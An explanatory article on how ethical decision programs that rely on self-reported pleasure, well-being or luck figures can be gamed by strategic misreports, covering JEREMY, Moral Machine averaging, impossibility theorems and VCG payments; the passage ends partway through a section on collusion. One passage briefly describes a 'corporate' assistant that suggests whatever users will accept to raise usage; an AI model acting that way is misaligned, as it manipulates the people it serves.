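# Self-reported utility and luck values in automated ethical decision systems, and the risk of manipulation

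## Ethical decision programs that ask people for numbers

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy whose researchers build programs that weigh moral considerations when choosing or recommending an action. Some of these programs follow fixed rules, and some learn from examples. Others calculate with numbers for how much pleasure an action would give someone, how likely that pleasure is, how badly off the person already is, and sometimes how much of that is due to bad luck. No instrument can measure these quantities, so a person has to enter them. If that person also gains or loses by the program's answer, a false number can benefit them more than a true one, and no one can tell from the number alone that it is false.

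A *report* is the value that a person enters into such a system; it may differ from the true value. In their survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) counted 48 systems with some ethical theory built in. They point out that designers who want a system to reflect the moral views of ordinary people must decide whose values to include, how to obtain them and how to combine them. When figures are self-reported, the way the program combines them can affect what people report, because someone who knows the method can choose a report to influence the result.

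### JEREMY

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe JEREMY, an early and very simple arithmetical program that implements hedonistic act utilitarianism. This theory, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, among others, holds that the right action is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone it affects equally. They started with this theory because it already looks like a calculation.

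The user types in a description of an action and the name of a person it affects, then picks one of five levels for the effect on that person: very pleasurable, somewhat pleasurable, neither, somewhat displeasurable or very displeasurable. JEREMY scores these 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The user also picks a likelihood, which counts as 0.8 (very likely), 0.5 (somewhat likely) or 0.2 (not very likely), and repeats all this for each person and each action. The program multiplies level by likelihood, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie. In symbols, the total for an action *a* is

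S(*a*) = Σᵢ pᵢ(*a*) × qᵢ(*a*)

where pᵢ(*a*) is the pleasure score of person *i* under that action and qᵢ(*a*) the likelihood. The scale is coarse. Five levels and three likelihoods yield only 13 different products, from −1.6 to 1.6, and even a pleasure that is certain to come counts as 0.8 likely.

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe rent a house together, and a quiet room at the back has become free. Ana or Ben could move into it, or the three could turn it into a shared study. All three report their figures honestly. Ana is nearly sure she would love the room. Ben would love it too, but is less sure that he would sleep better there. Ben would very likely be somewhat displeased if Ana got the room, and Ana might be somewhat displeased if Ben did. Chloe sleeps next door to Ana and might enjoy the silence if Ana moved, but a move by Ben would make no difference to her. A study would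 probably benefit Ana a little and Ben less. Chloe would like one very much but doubts that she would ever find it empty.

| | Ana gets the room | Ben gets the room | Shared study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Ben | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Chloe | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
| **Total** | **1.3** | **0.5** | **1.1** |

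JEREMY recommends that Ana take the room, which scores only 0.2 higher than the study. If Chloe were slightly more hopeful about the study and picked "somewhat likely", the study's total would rise to 1.7 and it would score higher than the room.

The sum also requires an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. JEREMY's scoring simply stipulates that "very pleasurable" is worth 2 whether Ana or Ben picks it. If Ben finds most things very pleasurable, the total does not adjust for this.

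Anderson and colleagues thought that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as a human being, and perhaps better, because it calculates strictly, is impartial and can consider every possible action. They added the condition that it be "given the same data that human beings would need". This condition is important because the machine has none of these advantages until somebody enters the data. They moved on from JEREMY for a different reason, noting that most ethicists reject the theory because it can justify violating one person's rights whenever the total comes out higher.

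### What other principles need to know

Pleasure and likelihood are the inputs for one moral theory, act utilitarianism. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2024), in *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems*, reviewed 81 papers and arranged the moral principles in them into a taxonomy of 21, which call for quite different inputs. Even for act utilitarianism, the survey gives a formula that multiplies intensity by probability and duration, whereas JEREMY leaves out duration. In the house example, duration would matter if Ana planned to move out in the spring.

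A program that follows maximin, a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls, chooses the action that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible. If the products in the table stand in for how well off people are, the lowest figure is −0.8 when Ana gets the room, −0.5 when Ben does and 0.2 with the study, so maximin picks the study. Maximin uses only the lowest figure in each column, whereas a utilitarian sum uses every figure. The products are a rough stand-in because JEREMY collects changes in people's pleasure, while maximin concerns how well off they end up. A maximin program would therefore also need each person's starting level. For example, Chloe might be so miserable in her present room that she is the worst-off person whatever happens.

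Likelihoods are a further complication. Woodgate and Ajmeri repeat an example of Sunstein's in which one option offers a 70% chance of gaining £100 and a 30% chance of losing £30, and the other offers an even chance of gaining or losing £10. The first has an expected gain of £61 and the second has an expected gain of zero, yet maximin favours the second because its worst outcome is a loss of £10 rather than £30.

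*Luck egalitarianism* is the view that no one should be worse off than others through brute luck, meaning luck that does not come from a risk the person chose to take. The survey suggests that a program could give each person a weighting that offsets the effects of luck and then distribute equally, allowing for the weighting, but it gives no formula. The simplest way to add this to JEREMY is to multiply each person's figures by a luck weight. This is a hybrid, because a strict luck egalitarian would want to equalise rather than add. If a burst pipe ruined Ben's old room, he might get a weight of 2 and the others 1. The total for Ana's move then falls to 0.5, the study comes to 1.3 and Ben's move to 1.5, so Ben gets the room. If Ben's weight is 1.5 instead, the study wins with 1.2, against 1.0 for Ben and 0.9 for Ana. Changing Ben's luck weight is enough to change who gets the room, even though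 nobody's pleasure has changed.

All these calculations require *cardinal reports*, which state as a number how much a person values each option. An *ordinal report* gives only the person's ranking of the options. Ana and Chloe both rank Ana's move first, the study second and Ben's move last, so their ordinal reports are identical, even though Ana's values range from 1.6 to −0.5 and Chloe's only from 0.5 to 0. Some principles require only rankings. For example, an allocation is envy-free if no one prefers another person's share to their own, which can be checked using each person's ranking of the shares.

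Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, state what kind of measurement each of the main principles of distributive justice requires. Strict equality and desert both need a cardinal scale that allows comparison between people. Giving everyone enough, or giving priority to the worse-off, also needs a cardinal scale. They are writing about resources that an agency can count, such as places on a training scheme for jobseekers. Treating a pleasure score as the same kind of number has far less justification.

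### Brute luck and chosen risk

*Option luck*, the counterpart of brute luck, is the outcome of a deliberate gamble that the person could have foreseen and declined. Kuppler and colleagues take the distinction from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Luck egalitarians want to even out brute luck but not option luck. Ben's burst pipe looks like brute luck. If Ana had taken a cheap room above a bar, knowing the bar was there, her bad nights would be option luck and would give her no extra weight.

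Few cases are this clear. If the landlord had warned Ben about the pipes and he had stayed because the rent was low, it would be harder to say how much of the outcome was luck. This is partly because philosophers disagree about what makes someone responsible for an outcome. An investor whose shares go up had no control over the firm's fortunes, so if responsibility requires control, her gain is luck and should be corrected. But she chose to invest, and if choice is enough, her gain isn't luck. Others would ask whether she deserves the gain, perhaps because she is talented and works hard. Natural talent, though, is itself a standard example of brute luck, so the same problem arises there.

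People also choose some risks for good reasons. A parent who stays at home with a child knows that their lifetime earnings may suffer, so the loss is option luck on the standard definition. Some luck egalitarians would compensate the parent anyway, because childcare benefits society. Critics of luck egalitarianism find it too unforgiving and say people often have a right to help even when their bad luck is their own fault.

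Woodgate and Ajmeri raise the same difficulty for programmers, noting that it is often hard to define what lies within a person's genuine control. A program that takes luck as an input therefore faces a problem that it would not face with pleasure. There is presumably some fact about how much Ben would enjoy the room, even if only Ben has access to it. But two honest people can agree on every event in Ben's life, including the pipe and the warning, and still enter different numbers for his luck. A designer could ask only about the events and fix the weights in advance. That would make the answers easier to compare, and perhaps to check, but the designer would be taking a side in the dispute on everyone's behalf.

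### Who enters figures about whom

In JEREMY's published design, one user enters the figures for everybody. The programs that followed it used duties instead of pleasure but still relied on a single user. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, the user of W.D. states how far each possible action satisfies or violates each of several moral duties, and the program picks the action with the highest weighted sum.

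MedEthEx, which Anderson and colleagues present as their main example, advises a health worker whose patient has refused a treatment whether to try again to persuade the patient or accept the refusal. A case consists of levels for three duties. Avoiding harm and doing good each range from −2 to 2, and respect for autonomy is −1, 1 or 2. The program was trained on ethicists' judgements of the right answers, and four of the 18 possible cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the rest. In a new case, the health worker's answers to questions on the screen determine the levels, and the patient enters nothing.

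*A New Architecture for Making Moral Agents* (Azad-Manjiri, 2014) describes another adviser for health workers based on the same biomedical principles. The program uses a decision tree that learns from demonstrations. Woodgate and Ajmeri list it among programs that select the choice with the highest utility, but Azad-Manjiri classes the underlying theory as deontological, or based on duties, so the program is poor evidence about self-reported pleasure.

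A closer example of the problem is the artificial sales agent in Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee (2009), which learns which selling tactics are ethical from the human buyer's feedback. The buyer rates the pleasure and displeasure that the deal brought, and how long each lasted, on a six-step scale from 0 (none) to 1 (very high). In the paper's example, the agent sells an item that lacks a property the buyer wanted, and conceals this. The buyer reports average pleasure (0.6) of average duration (0.6) and high displeasure (0.8) of low duration (0.4), so the score is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.04. The agent labels any score below 0.2 "full unethical", stores the case under that label and consults it in later sales.

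Here an affected person reports her own experience, and her report affects how the agent treats the next customer. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee treat the feedback as accurate. They say that the score in the example lies between 0 and 1, but the formula gives a negative score whenever displeasure outweighs pleasure. Even a buyer who felt neither would give the seller a score of 0, which means fully unethical.

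Honesty depends more on who enters figures about whom than on the choice of formula. When someone seeks advice for himself about a decision that is his alone, a false entry only spoils the advice. He may still fool himself. Anderson and colleagues worry that a theory of duties without a fixed procedure lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, and a user who adjusts his figures until the program agrees with him does much the same. No rule for combining reports can prevent this, because there is only one report.

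When one user, Ana, enters the figures for everyone, she can favor herself by lowering Ben's figures instead of exaggerating her own pleasure. Even if she is honest, she has to guess how well Ben sleeps. The arithmetic can't protect Ben, but he can watch what she enters, or the house can ask someone without a stake in the result to enter the figures. In EthEl, an eldercare system that Tolmeijer and colleagues describe, an overseer enters when the patient should take a medicine, how much harm a missed dose could do, and how many hours the harm would take to reach its maximum.

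If Ana, Ben and Chloe each filled in their own row, JEREMY's arithmetic would be the same as before. But each of them knows things the others don't and controls a row that helps decide who gets the room. The rule for combining their reports can then reward or punish honesty, so choosing it is a matter for economics as much as for ethics.

### Where the work stood in 2025

JEREMY and MedEthEx are early programs, now twenty years old. *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Woodgate, 2025) describes two newer designs, both for groups of software agents that act in a shared environment. RAWL·E agents apply maximin while they learn social norms, and their societies were fairer and had higher social welfare than societies of agents without maximin. PriENE agents combine several principles in each decision, and their societies were fairer and more sustainable than those whose agents used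 a single principle.

Both results come from simulations of berry harvesting, in which no person could gain from a false figure. Woodgate's plans include more realistic scenarios and ways to account for stakeholders' beliefs and preferences. Accounting for these would again involve people with an interest in the outcome, whether the system asks them for figures directly or learns its ethical weights from many people's judgements.

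### Misreports, mechanisms and incentives

A *misreport* is a report that the person knows to be false and makes in order to change the decision. Suppose Ana enters "very pleasurable" for a room that turns out to be damp. This is an honest error if she expected to love the room, and a misreport if she already knew about the damp and entered those words to win the room. The program receives a 2 either way. Honest errors also occur because people read "very" and "somewhat" differently, are bad at judging likelihoods, and disagree about what counts as luck. Clearer questions should reduce errors of this kind, but they only make it easier for someone who means to mislead to see what to enter. *Verification*, which means checking a report against evidence that the reporter does not control, can catch both honest errors and misreports where such evidence exists. A plumber's invoice might verify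 Ben's report about his pipe, but it is harder to think of equivalent evidence for Ana's enjoyment.

A *mechanism* is a rule that turns everyone's reports into a decision and, in some cases, payments. Majority votes and auctions are mechanisms, and so is JEREMY's sum when several people supply the rows. A person is *pivotal* if her report changes the decision that the others' reports would have produced. In the house example with honest reports and no luck weights, removing Ana's row changes the totals to −0.3 for her move, 1.0 for Ben's and 0.6 for the study. Ben would then get the room, so Ana is pivotal. Ana still gets the room if only Ben's row or only Chloe's is removed, so neither of them is pivotal.

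A mechanism is *strategyproof* if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. This standard is demanding, because a mechanism fails it if even one combination of reports lets someone do better by lying. Drawing lots for the room meets the standard because a lottery doesn't use the reports at all, so strategyproofness is of little use unless the mechanism also produces decent decisions.

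*Incentive-compatible* is a broader term than *strategyproof*. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is each person's best choice, either always, which makes it strategyproof, or on average when the others are honest. Economists call the weaker version Bayesian because each person weighs the reports the others might make by their probability. Under a mechanism that is incentive-compatible only in this weaker sense, Ben may see what Ana and Chloe entered and wish he had lied, even though he had no reason to expect lying to serve him better before he saw their entries.

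## What theory says about why false numbers pay

### Ann, Bo and a five-level scale

Suppose Ann and Bo use a version of JEREMY in which each person fills in their own row. They must choose between two actions, A and B, and every likelihood counts as 0.8. Ann would find A somewhat pleasurable (1) and B neutral (0). Bo would find A neutral (0) and B very pleasurable (2). If both report honestly, A scores 0.8 and B scores 1.6, so the program recommends B. This is the right answer for an act utilitarian, because Bo would gain more from B than Ann would from A.

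Ann would still rather have A. If she enters 2 for A and −2 for B, the totals become 1.6 for A and 0 for B, so she gets A, and Bo loses twice as much as she gains. But Bo can do the same by entering −2 for A and 2 for B, and then both actions score 0.

| | Total for A | Total for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.8 | 1.6 | B |
| Ann exaggerates | 1.6 | 0 | A |
| Both exaggerate | 0 | 0 | Tie |

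A tie leaves Ann and Bo to settle the matter themselves. Their entries are now mirror images, so a reader can see which action each of them prefers but not how strongly, and can't tell that Bo cares twice as much as Ann.

The most extreme entry is also the safest for Ann. With only two actions, her row affects the result only through the gap between her two figures, and widening that gap in favour of A can never make A lose. A smaller lie may not be enough, since if she raises A to 2 and leaves B at 0 while Bo is honest, the two actions only tie. So unless lying bothers her, Ann has no reason to enter anything except 2 and −2, even if she doesn't know what Bo will do.

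In a larger group where everyone reasons this way, the program in effect counts votes, regardless of how strongly each person feels. Suppose two people like A slightly (1 for A, 0 for B) and a third would love B and hate A (2 for B, −2 for A). Honest reports give 0 for A and 1.6 for B, so B wins. If everyone reports the ends of the scale, A wins by 1.6 to −1.6.

Without an upper limit, the person who is losing can always win by entering a larger number. If Ann enters 10 for A and Bo enters 11 for B, Ann can raise her figure to 12, and Bo can then raise his. No pair of reports exists that both would leave unchanged, so the result depends on who enters a number last or on how many digits the input box accepts. JEREMY's limits of 2 and −2 prevent this escalation, but they give people no incentive to report honestly.

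### A different lie for each principle

If a system maximizes the utilitarian sum, Ann gains by exaggerating how much is at stake for her, but if it uses maximin, which protects the worst-off person, she gains by appearing worse off than she is.

In another invented case, well-being is measured from 0 to 10. Action A would leave Ann at 6 and Bo at 3, and action B would leave Ann at 5 and Bo at 7. Maximin picks B because its lowest figure is 5, while A's is 3. Ann can reverse this by reporting that B would leave her at 2. Exaggerating how much she would enjoy A would not help her, because Bo's 3 would still be the lowest figure under A. Bo can respond by reporting that A would leave him at 1, and the two can go on lowering their figures until both reach 0 and the actions tie. A maximin program that asks people for their starting levels gives all of them a reason to understate their well-being.

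Exaggerating bad luck can benefit a person even when the system divides a resource instead of choosing a single option. A system might share out 100 units of something, such as hours of home help, in proportion to each person's reported misfortune. Two people with true misfortunes of 2 and 3 get 40 and 60 units. If the first person reports 10 instead of 2, he gets 100 × 10/13, or about 77 units. If the second person also reports 10, they get 50 each, so she gets 10 fewer units than if both had been honest, even though her luck is worse.

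When a program chooses between two actions, as in Ann's case, a lie can help only if it changes the choice. Here the program divides something up, so every extra point of reported misfortune brings a little more. The gains shrink as the figure rises. Raising it from 2 to 10 gains the first person about 37 units, and raising it from 10 to 20 gains him only another 10. But he can tell that a higher figure will help without knowing the other person's report.

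An inflated luck weight can change the result just as a false pleasure score can. In the hybrid that multiplies each person's pleasure figures by a weight for bad luck, Ann's honest figures give A a score of 0.8. If she can get her weight raised from 1 to 3, A scores 2.4 and beats Bo's 1.6, even though every pleasure figure is true. Limiting the pleasure scale therefore helps little if the luck weight has no limit.

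Which lie helps a person depends on the principle the program follows, so someone who doesn't know the principle may choose the wrong lie. A designer could keep the formula secret to discourage lying, but that seems a poor solution for an ethical decision system, whose users can reasonably expect to know how it reached its answer.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that, under fairly general conditions, no formula removes the incentive to report false numbers. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) states that, with at least three options, any deterministic strategyproof mechanism that can select every option is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular person's favourite always wins. A dictatorship is trivially strategyproof, because the dictator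 gets what she wants by telling the truth and nobody else's report matters.

Each condition matters because dropping it might make it possible to avoid the theorem's conclusion. *Deterministic* excludes any use of chance, such as drawing lots. The mechanism must be able to select every option because otherwise a designer could rule out all but two in advance and hold a majority vote, which is strategyproof. The theorem also assumes that people may rank the options in any order. If the options were room temperatures, and everyone preferred temperatures closer to their own ideal, many rankings could never occur and the theorem would not apply. The mechanism also can't charge or pay anyone.

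With two actions, Ann had a single lie that was safe whatever Bo did, but a third option changes that. Suppose her true levels are 2 for A, 0 for C and −2 for B, and several other people are also filling in rows. All likelihoods are equal, so the 0.8 can be left out. What she should enter for C now depends on the others.

| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First case: the others' total** | 0 | 0 | 3 | |
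| Ann is honest | 2 | −2 | 3 | C |
| Ann lowers C to −2 | 2 | −2 | 1 | A |
| **Second case: the others' total** | −4 | 3 | 0 | |
| Ann is honest | −2 | 1 | 0 | B |
| Ann raises C to 2 | −2 | 1 | 2 | C |

In the first case Ann understates C to help her favourite. In the second her favourite has no chance, so she overstates C to keep out the option she likes least. Each lie works only in its own case, and an honest report gets her a worse result in both, so she has no report that is best whatever the others do. Voting theorists call adding up individual scores in this way *range voting*, and Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use it as their standard example of a rule that would maximise total welfare if people were honest but gives them reasons not to be.

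Textbooks usually state the theorem for ordinal reports. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that it also holds for cardinal reports, even though numbers give a designer more information than rankings do.

If everyone else's report is fixed, the options Ann can obtain by varying her numbers form her menu. If the mechanism is strategyproof, an honest report must get Ann her favourite item on that menu, since otherwise she could do better by entering numbers that produce it. Her favourite depends only on how she ranks the options, so changing her numbers without changing their order can't change the decision. The same reasoning applies to each of the others in turn. A strategyproof mechanism can therefore respond only to rankings, even if it collects numbers, so the original theorem applies.

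This argument assumes that Ann is never indifferent between two options and that the mechanism is deterministic. If the items on her menu were lotteries, her favourite could depend on how strongly she felt about each prize.

The argument holds even with only two options, which makes it more damaging to a utilitarian program than the theorem alone. No deterministic strategyproof mechanism without payments can take account of how strongly people feel. A majority vote gives Ann no reason to lie, but it counts her mild preference for A the same as Bo's strong preference for B, which is the difference the reported numbers were meant to capture.

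Theory can show that an incentive to lie exists, but finding out how many people act on it requires observation. The theorem guarantees that some combination of preferences and reports lets someone gain, but not that the combination is common or the gain large. Ann also needs a fair idea of what the others will enter before she knows whether to raise or lower C. She may guess wrong, not think about it, or tell the truth because she dislikes lying.

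### What makes a utility false

Ann's entry of 2 and −2 looked like a plain lie. It is surprisingly hard to say what was false about it.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen treat people's values as *von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities*, which are numbers that represent how a person ranks both gambles and guaranteed outcomes. Like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, these numbers have no natural unit or zero point. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. Ann's true values were 1 for A and 0 for B. Multiplying both by 4 and subtracting 2 gives the 2 and −2 she entered, so her false numbers described her own preferences as accurately as her true ones.

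A third option gives Ann more ways to report falsely. If her true values are 2 for A, 0 for C and −2 for B, then C lies halfway between the others, and she should be indifferent between having C for certain and tossing a coin for A or B. If she enters −2 for C, she denies that indifference, and no change of unit can make her report true. A false report about how Ann's own options compare is therefore well defined even if she and Bo share no unit, but a false report about how much she cares compared with Bo is well defined only if they share one.

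Theorists therefore have to supply one. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen set each person's least preferred option at 0 and their favourite at 1. They concede that this is arguably ad hoc, but argue that asking people to score options from 0 to 1 makes no sense without some such instruction. The convention assumes that everybody has the same amount at stake. Ann's values become 1 for A and 0 for B, Bo's become 0 and 1, and the result is the same tie that Ann and Bo reached earlier by exaggerating, although both are now being honest.

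Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen say that a majority vote between two options maximises total welfare, yet a majority vote could easily go against a person who cared far more than the rest. Both statements are correct, because the convention gives every person a gap of exactly 1 between the two options and so removes differences in intensity from the values being added up.

JEREMY uses words to define its levels instead, which a hedonist can defend more easily than someone who thinks of utility as preference, because pleasure is a feeling with a strength of its own. But "very pleasurable" still doesn't specify what to compare the pleasure with. If Ann takes the top level to mean the best option on offer and the bottom level to mean the worst, she will enter 2 and −2 in good faith, the same figures she would enter if she were being dishonest. Whether her entries are honest depends on what she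 thought the words meant, which nobody else can check.

Watching people choose between certain outcomes, instead of asking them for numbers, doesn't solve the problem, because such choices reveal only the order of their preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated person whose utility curve is known. A learning program reconstructed the curve from 30 simulated choices between pairs of options. The result produced the same preferences as the original curve but had a different shape. More choices of this kind would not have corrected the shape, because any curve that keeps the order fits them equally well. Choices between gambles would reveal more about the intensity of the person's preferences.

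### Averaging people's moral weights

Ann and Bo report how an action would affect them. Some researchers instead ask people for moral judgements about strangers and train a program on the answers, which changes what a person can lie about.

The best-known example uses data from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad et al., 2017) describes a system built from 18,254,285 of these choices, made by 1,303,778 people. The system uses each person's choices to estimate a weight for each of 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of children or whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. It then averages all 1.3 million sets of weights into one. For a new dilemma, it multiplies each outcome's features by the averaged weights, adds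 up the products and chooses the outcome with the highest total.

The system averages the models because a car with failed brakes has no time to poll a million of them. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their statistical model, a wide range of ordinary voting rules would accept the outcome with the highest score. To check how much averaging loses, they compared its choices with a vote among a large random sample of the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. This is good evidence that the average is a fair summary of the models, but weaker evidence about the people, because each person made only about 14 choices. In a simulation with invented voters, even models built from 30 choices per voter picked the right winner only 84.3% of the time.

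The system's scores are "utilities" only in the sense that they measure what people prefer. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) object to this measure in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* because people may prefer something out of prejudice. A utilitarian wants to maximise something valuable in itself, such as happiness. Measuring preferences does make dishonesty easier to define, because a visitor answers falsely if she picks one outcome while preferring the other. This definition needs no common unit.

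Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that visitors may be badly informed or in a hurry, but expect much of this noise to cancel out when they combine the models. They do not list strategic answers as a limitation. These would not cancel out in the same way, because people who want the same thing would all shift their answers in the same direction. The problem may be worse where the voters know the subject well. Some of the same researchers applied the approach to food donations with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, and the few dozen voters included representatives of the organisations that receive the food. Noothigattu and colleagues praise these voters as well informed and thoughtful, but the voters also have something to gain from the weights.

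Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what happens when people answer such a system strategically. Their model has a majority and a minority group, and everyone in a group has the same moral weights. People report their weights directly instead of answering dilemmas. Each set of weights can be drawn as an arrow. Only its direction matters, because doubling every weight leaves every choice the same, so Feffer and colleagues give every arrow a length of one. If the two groups' arrows point the same way, the groups agree about every pair of outcomes. At 90 degrees they disagree about half of the pairs, and at 180 degrees about all of them. The system averages the arrows, counting each group by its share of the population, and chooses according to the direction of the result.

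Even if everybody is honest, a minority with 30% of the population always wins less than 30% of the disputed cases in the model. Its share is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. This share shrinks as the groups move further apart, because opposed arrows partly cancel and leave mostly the majority's direction. The figures below apply the formula to a minority of 30%.

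| Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins if all are honest | Disputes it wins in a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 28% | 0% |
| 90° | 26% | 0% |
| 150° | 13% | 0% |
| 170° | 4% | No such equilibrium |

A *pure equilibrium* is a pair of definite reports, with no randomising, from which neither group can gain by changing its report alone. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever one exists, the majority wins every dispute. Because the majority has more people, its report counts for more in the average and can offset the minority's. So whatever the minority reports, the majority can always find a report that makes the average point in exactly the same direction as its own true weights. If the average pointed anywhere else, the majority would want to change its report, so the reports would not be in equilibrium.

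When the groups are at 90 degrees, the minority's best report is its true one. The majority's best report points its arrow about 25 degrees away from its true direction, on the side opposite the minority. This offset cancels the minority's pull on the average, which then points in the majority's true direction. The minority would get its way in about a quarter of the disputes if both groups reported honestly, but the majority's misreport reduces that to none.

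A pure equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. The limit is about 155° for a minority of 30% and about 125° for one of 45%. Beyond the limit, whatever the two groups report, at least one of them will want to change its report. The same happens in Ann and Bo's contest without an upper limit, but for a different reason. Here every arrow has the same length, so neither group can use Ann's original trick of entering bigger numbers. Fixing the size of people's reports stops them from exaggerating, but they can still gain by misrepresenting the balance of their views.

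These results depend on a very simple model. It assumes that everyone in a group has identical moral views, which is not true of any real group, and Feffer and colleagues say they assumed this only to make the effect of averaging clear. They also treat each group as a single player, though they argue informally that its members would not need to conspire as long as they knew the group sizes and the direction of the average. This is the least convincing part when the model is applied to Moral Machine. One visitor in 1.3 million has almost no effect on the average, and even to have that effect she would need to convert the tilt she wanted into answers to 13 dilemmas. The model fits a panel of a few dozen people with known interests, like the one for food donations, much better. Using the median of each weight instead of the average would remove an individual's reason to lie, but in this model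 the majority would then win every dispute even when everyone was honest.

### When the system serves only one person

In all these cases, people lie to outweigh somebody else, but Benavoli and colleagues analyse a situation with nobody to outweigh. In their *assistance game*, a person has preferences that only she knows, and a machine assistant's only aim is to satisfy them. She sends the assistant her choices between pairs of options, which it uses to estimate her utilities. It can then carry out a new suggestion, leave things as they are, or let her decide.

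They conclude that an honest message is always her best one. The assistant will do whatever appears best for her, so a false message can only mislead it about what that is, and she would be the one harmed. Ann gained from her false figures because the program also took Bo's interests into account. Without Bo, her honest figures would have got her A straight away.

Benavoli and colleagues allow one exception, for a user who can foresee her own mistakes. Suppose a new option would be better for her than the present arrangement, but she knows she would choose the present arrangement by mistake if the assistant let her decide. They say that her best message is then one that misleads the assistant into ranking the present arrangement higher as well. This use of "best" is odd and seems to make sense only by the standard of the choice she is about to make, since by her underlying utility she would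 be better off with the new option. They add that the strategy depends on one particular mistake and should not be best for a user who deals with the assistant repeatedly and cares about her long-run results, but they leave the proof of this to future work.

The assumption that the assistant has no other aim is demanding. Benavoli and colleagues themselves describe a "corporate" strategy, in which the assistant suggests whatever the user is most likely to accept. They note that companies that charge by use earn more when people use their systems often. An assistant built to increase usage would no longer serve only its user, and she might have reason to manage what it knows about her.

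Their main example also includes a second person. An employee of an online shop asks the assistant whether to refund a customer who says a product is defective. The employee wants a good decision for the shop and has no reason to mislead an assistant with the same goal. The customer wants the money, and the assistant has to consider the possibility that the product works and the customer is lying.

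## What theory offers through payments

Charging people lets a strategyproof mechanism take account of how strongly they feel, because someone who must pay to change a decision will want to change it only if the result is worth the price. By the early 1970s, economists had worked out how to set that price so that an honest report is always best for the person making it.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

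The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, or VCG, takes its name from three economists who published versions of it in 1961, 1971 and 1973. Each person reports what each option is worth to them in money. The mechanism chooses the option with the highest reported total and charges each person the loss that their report causes the others. If rⱼ(x) is what person *j* reports for option *x*, and x* is the chosen option, then person *i* pays

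pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x*)

The first term is the highest total the others could have had without person *i*. The second is the total they get from the chosen option. If person *i* isn't pivotal, the two terms are equal and person *i* pays nothing.

The proof that honesty is best takes only a few lines. If v(x) is what option *x* is truly worth to Ann, she ends up with

v(x*) − p = [v(x*) + the others' total for x*] − [the others' highest total without her]

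Her report can't affect the second bracket. When she reports v honestly, the mechanism chooses the option that maximises the first bracket, so no other report can get her a better result, whatever the others enter. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, credit this result to Groves and Loeb.

Suppose Ann wants to practise the trumpet in the evenings (A), and her neighbours Bo and Cy would rather have quiet (B). A is worth £30 more than B to Ann, £20 less to Bo and £25 less to Cy.

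| | Ann reports +30 | Ann reports +50 |
|---|---|---|
| Total for A over B | −15 | +5 |
| Decision | B | A |
| Ann pays | 0 | 45 |
| Bo pays | 5 | 0 |
| Cy pays | 10 | 0 |

If everyone is honest, B wins by 15. Without Bo, A would have won by 5, so he pays 5. Without Cy, A would have won by 10, so she pays 10. Ann's report doesn't change the outcome, so she pays nothing. If she reports +50 instead, A wins and she gets her practice, but she pays 45, the combined loss of Bo and Cy, for something worth 30 to her.

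Ann in effect chooses between A for £45 and B for nothing. Her report only determines which she gets, while Bo and Cy's reports set the price. She therefore can't gain by exaggerating, and unlike a fine for lying, this works without anyone having to find out whether her number was true. Bo can't gain by understating his dislike of the trumpet either. He pays £5 for any report that keeps B ahead, and if he goes so low that A wins, he saves £5 but loses quiet worth £20 to him. Laboratory tests are needed to show whether people work this out for themselves.

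The mechanism suits a one-off decision in some ways, since it needs no history and no knowledge of what people believe about each other. But it isn't neutral about who should pay. Bo and Cy pay £15 between them to keep the quiet they already had, because the formula treats a wish for noise and a wish for silence alike and gives nobody a prior right to either. The proof also relies on the program choosing the option with the highest sum, so it doesn't apply to a program that follows maximin.

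### Collusion and invented participants

The proof assumes that each person acts alone. If Bo and Cy agree to report −100 each, the total is −170 and B wins. Removing either report alone would leave the total at −70, and B would still win, so neither person is pivotal and neither pays. They get the same quiet as before and save £15.

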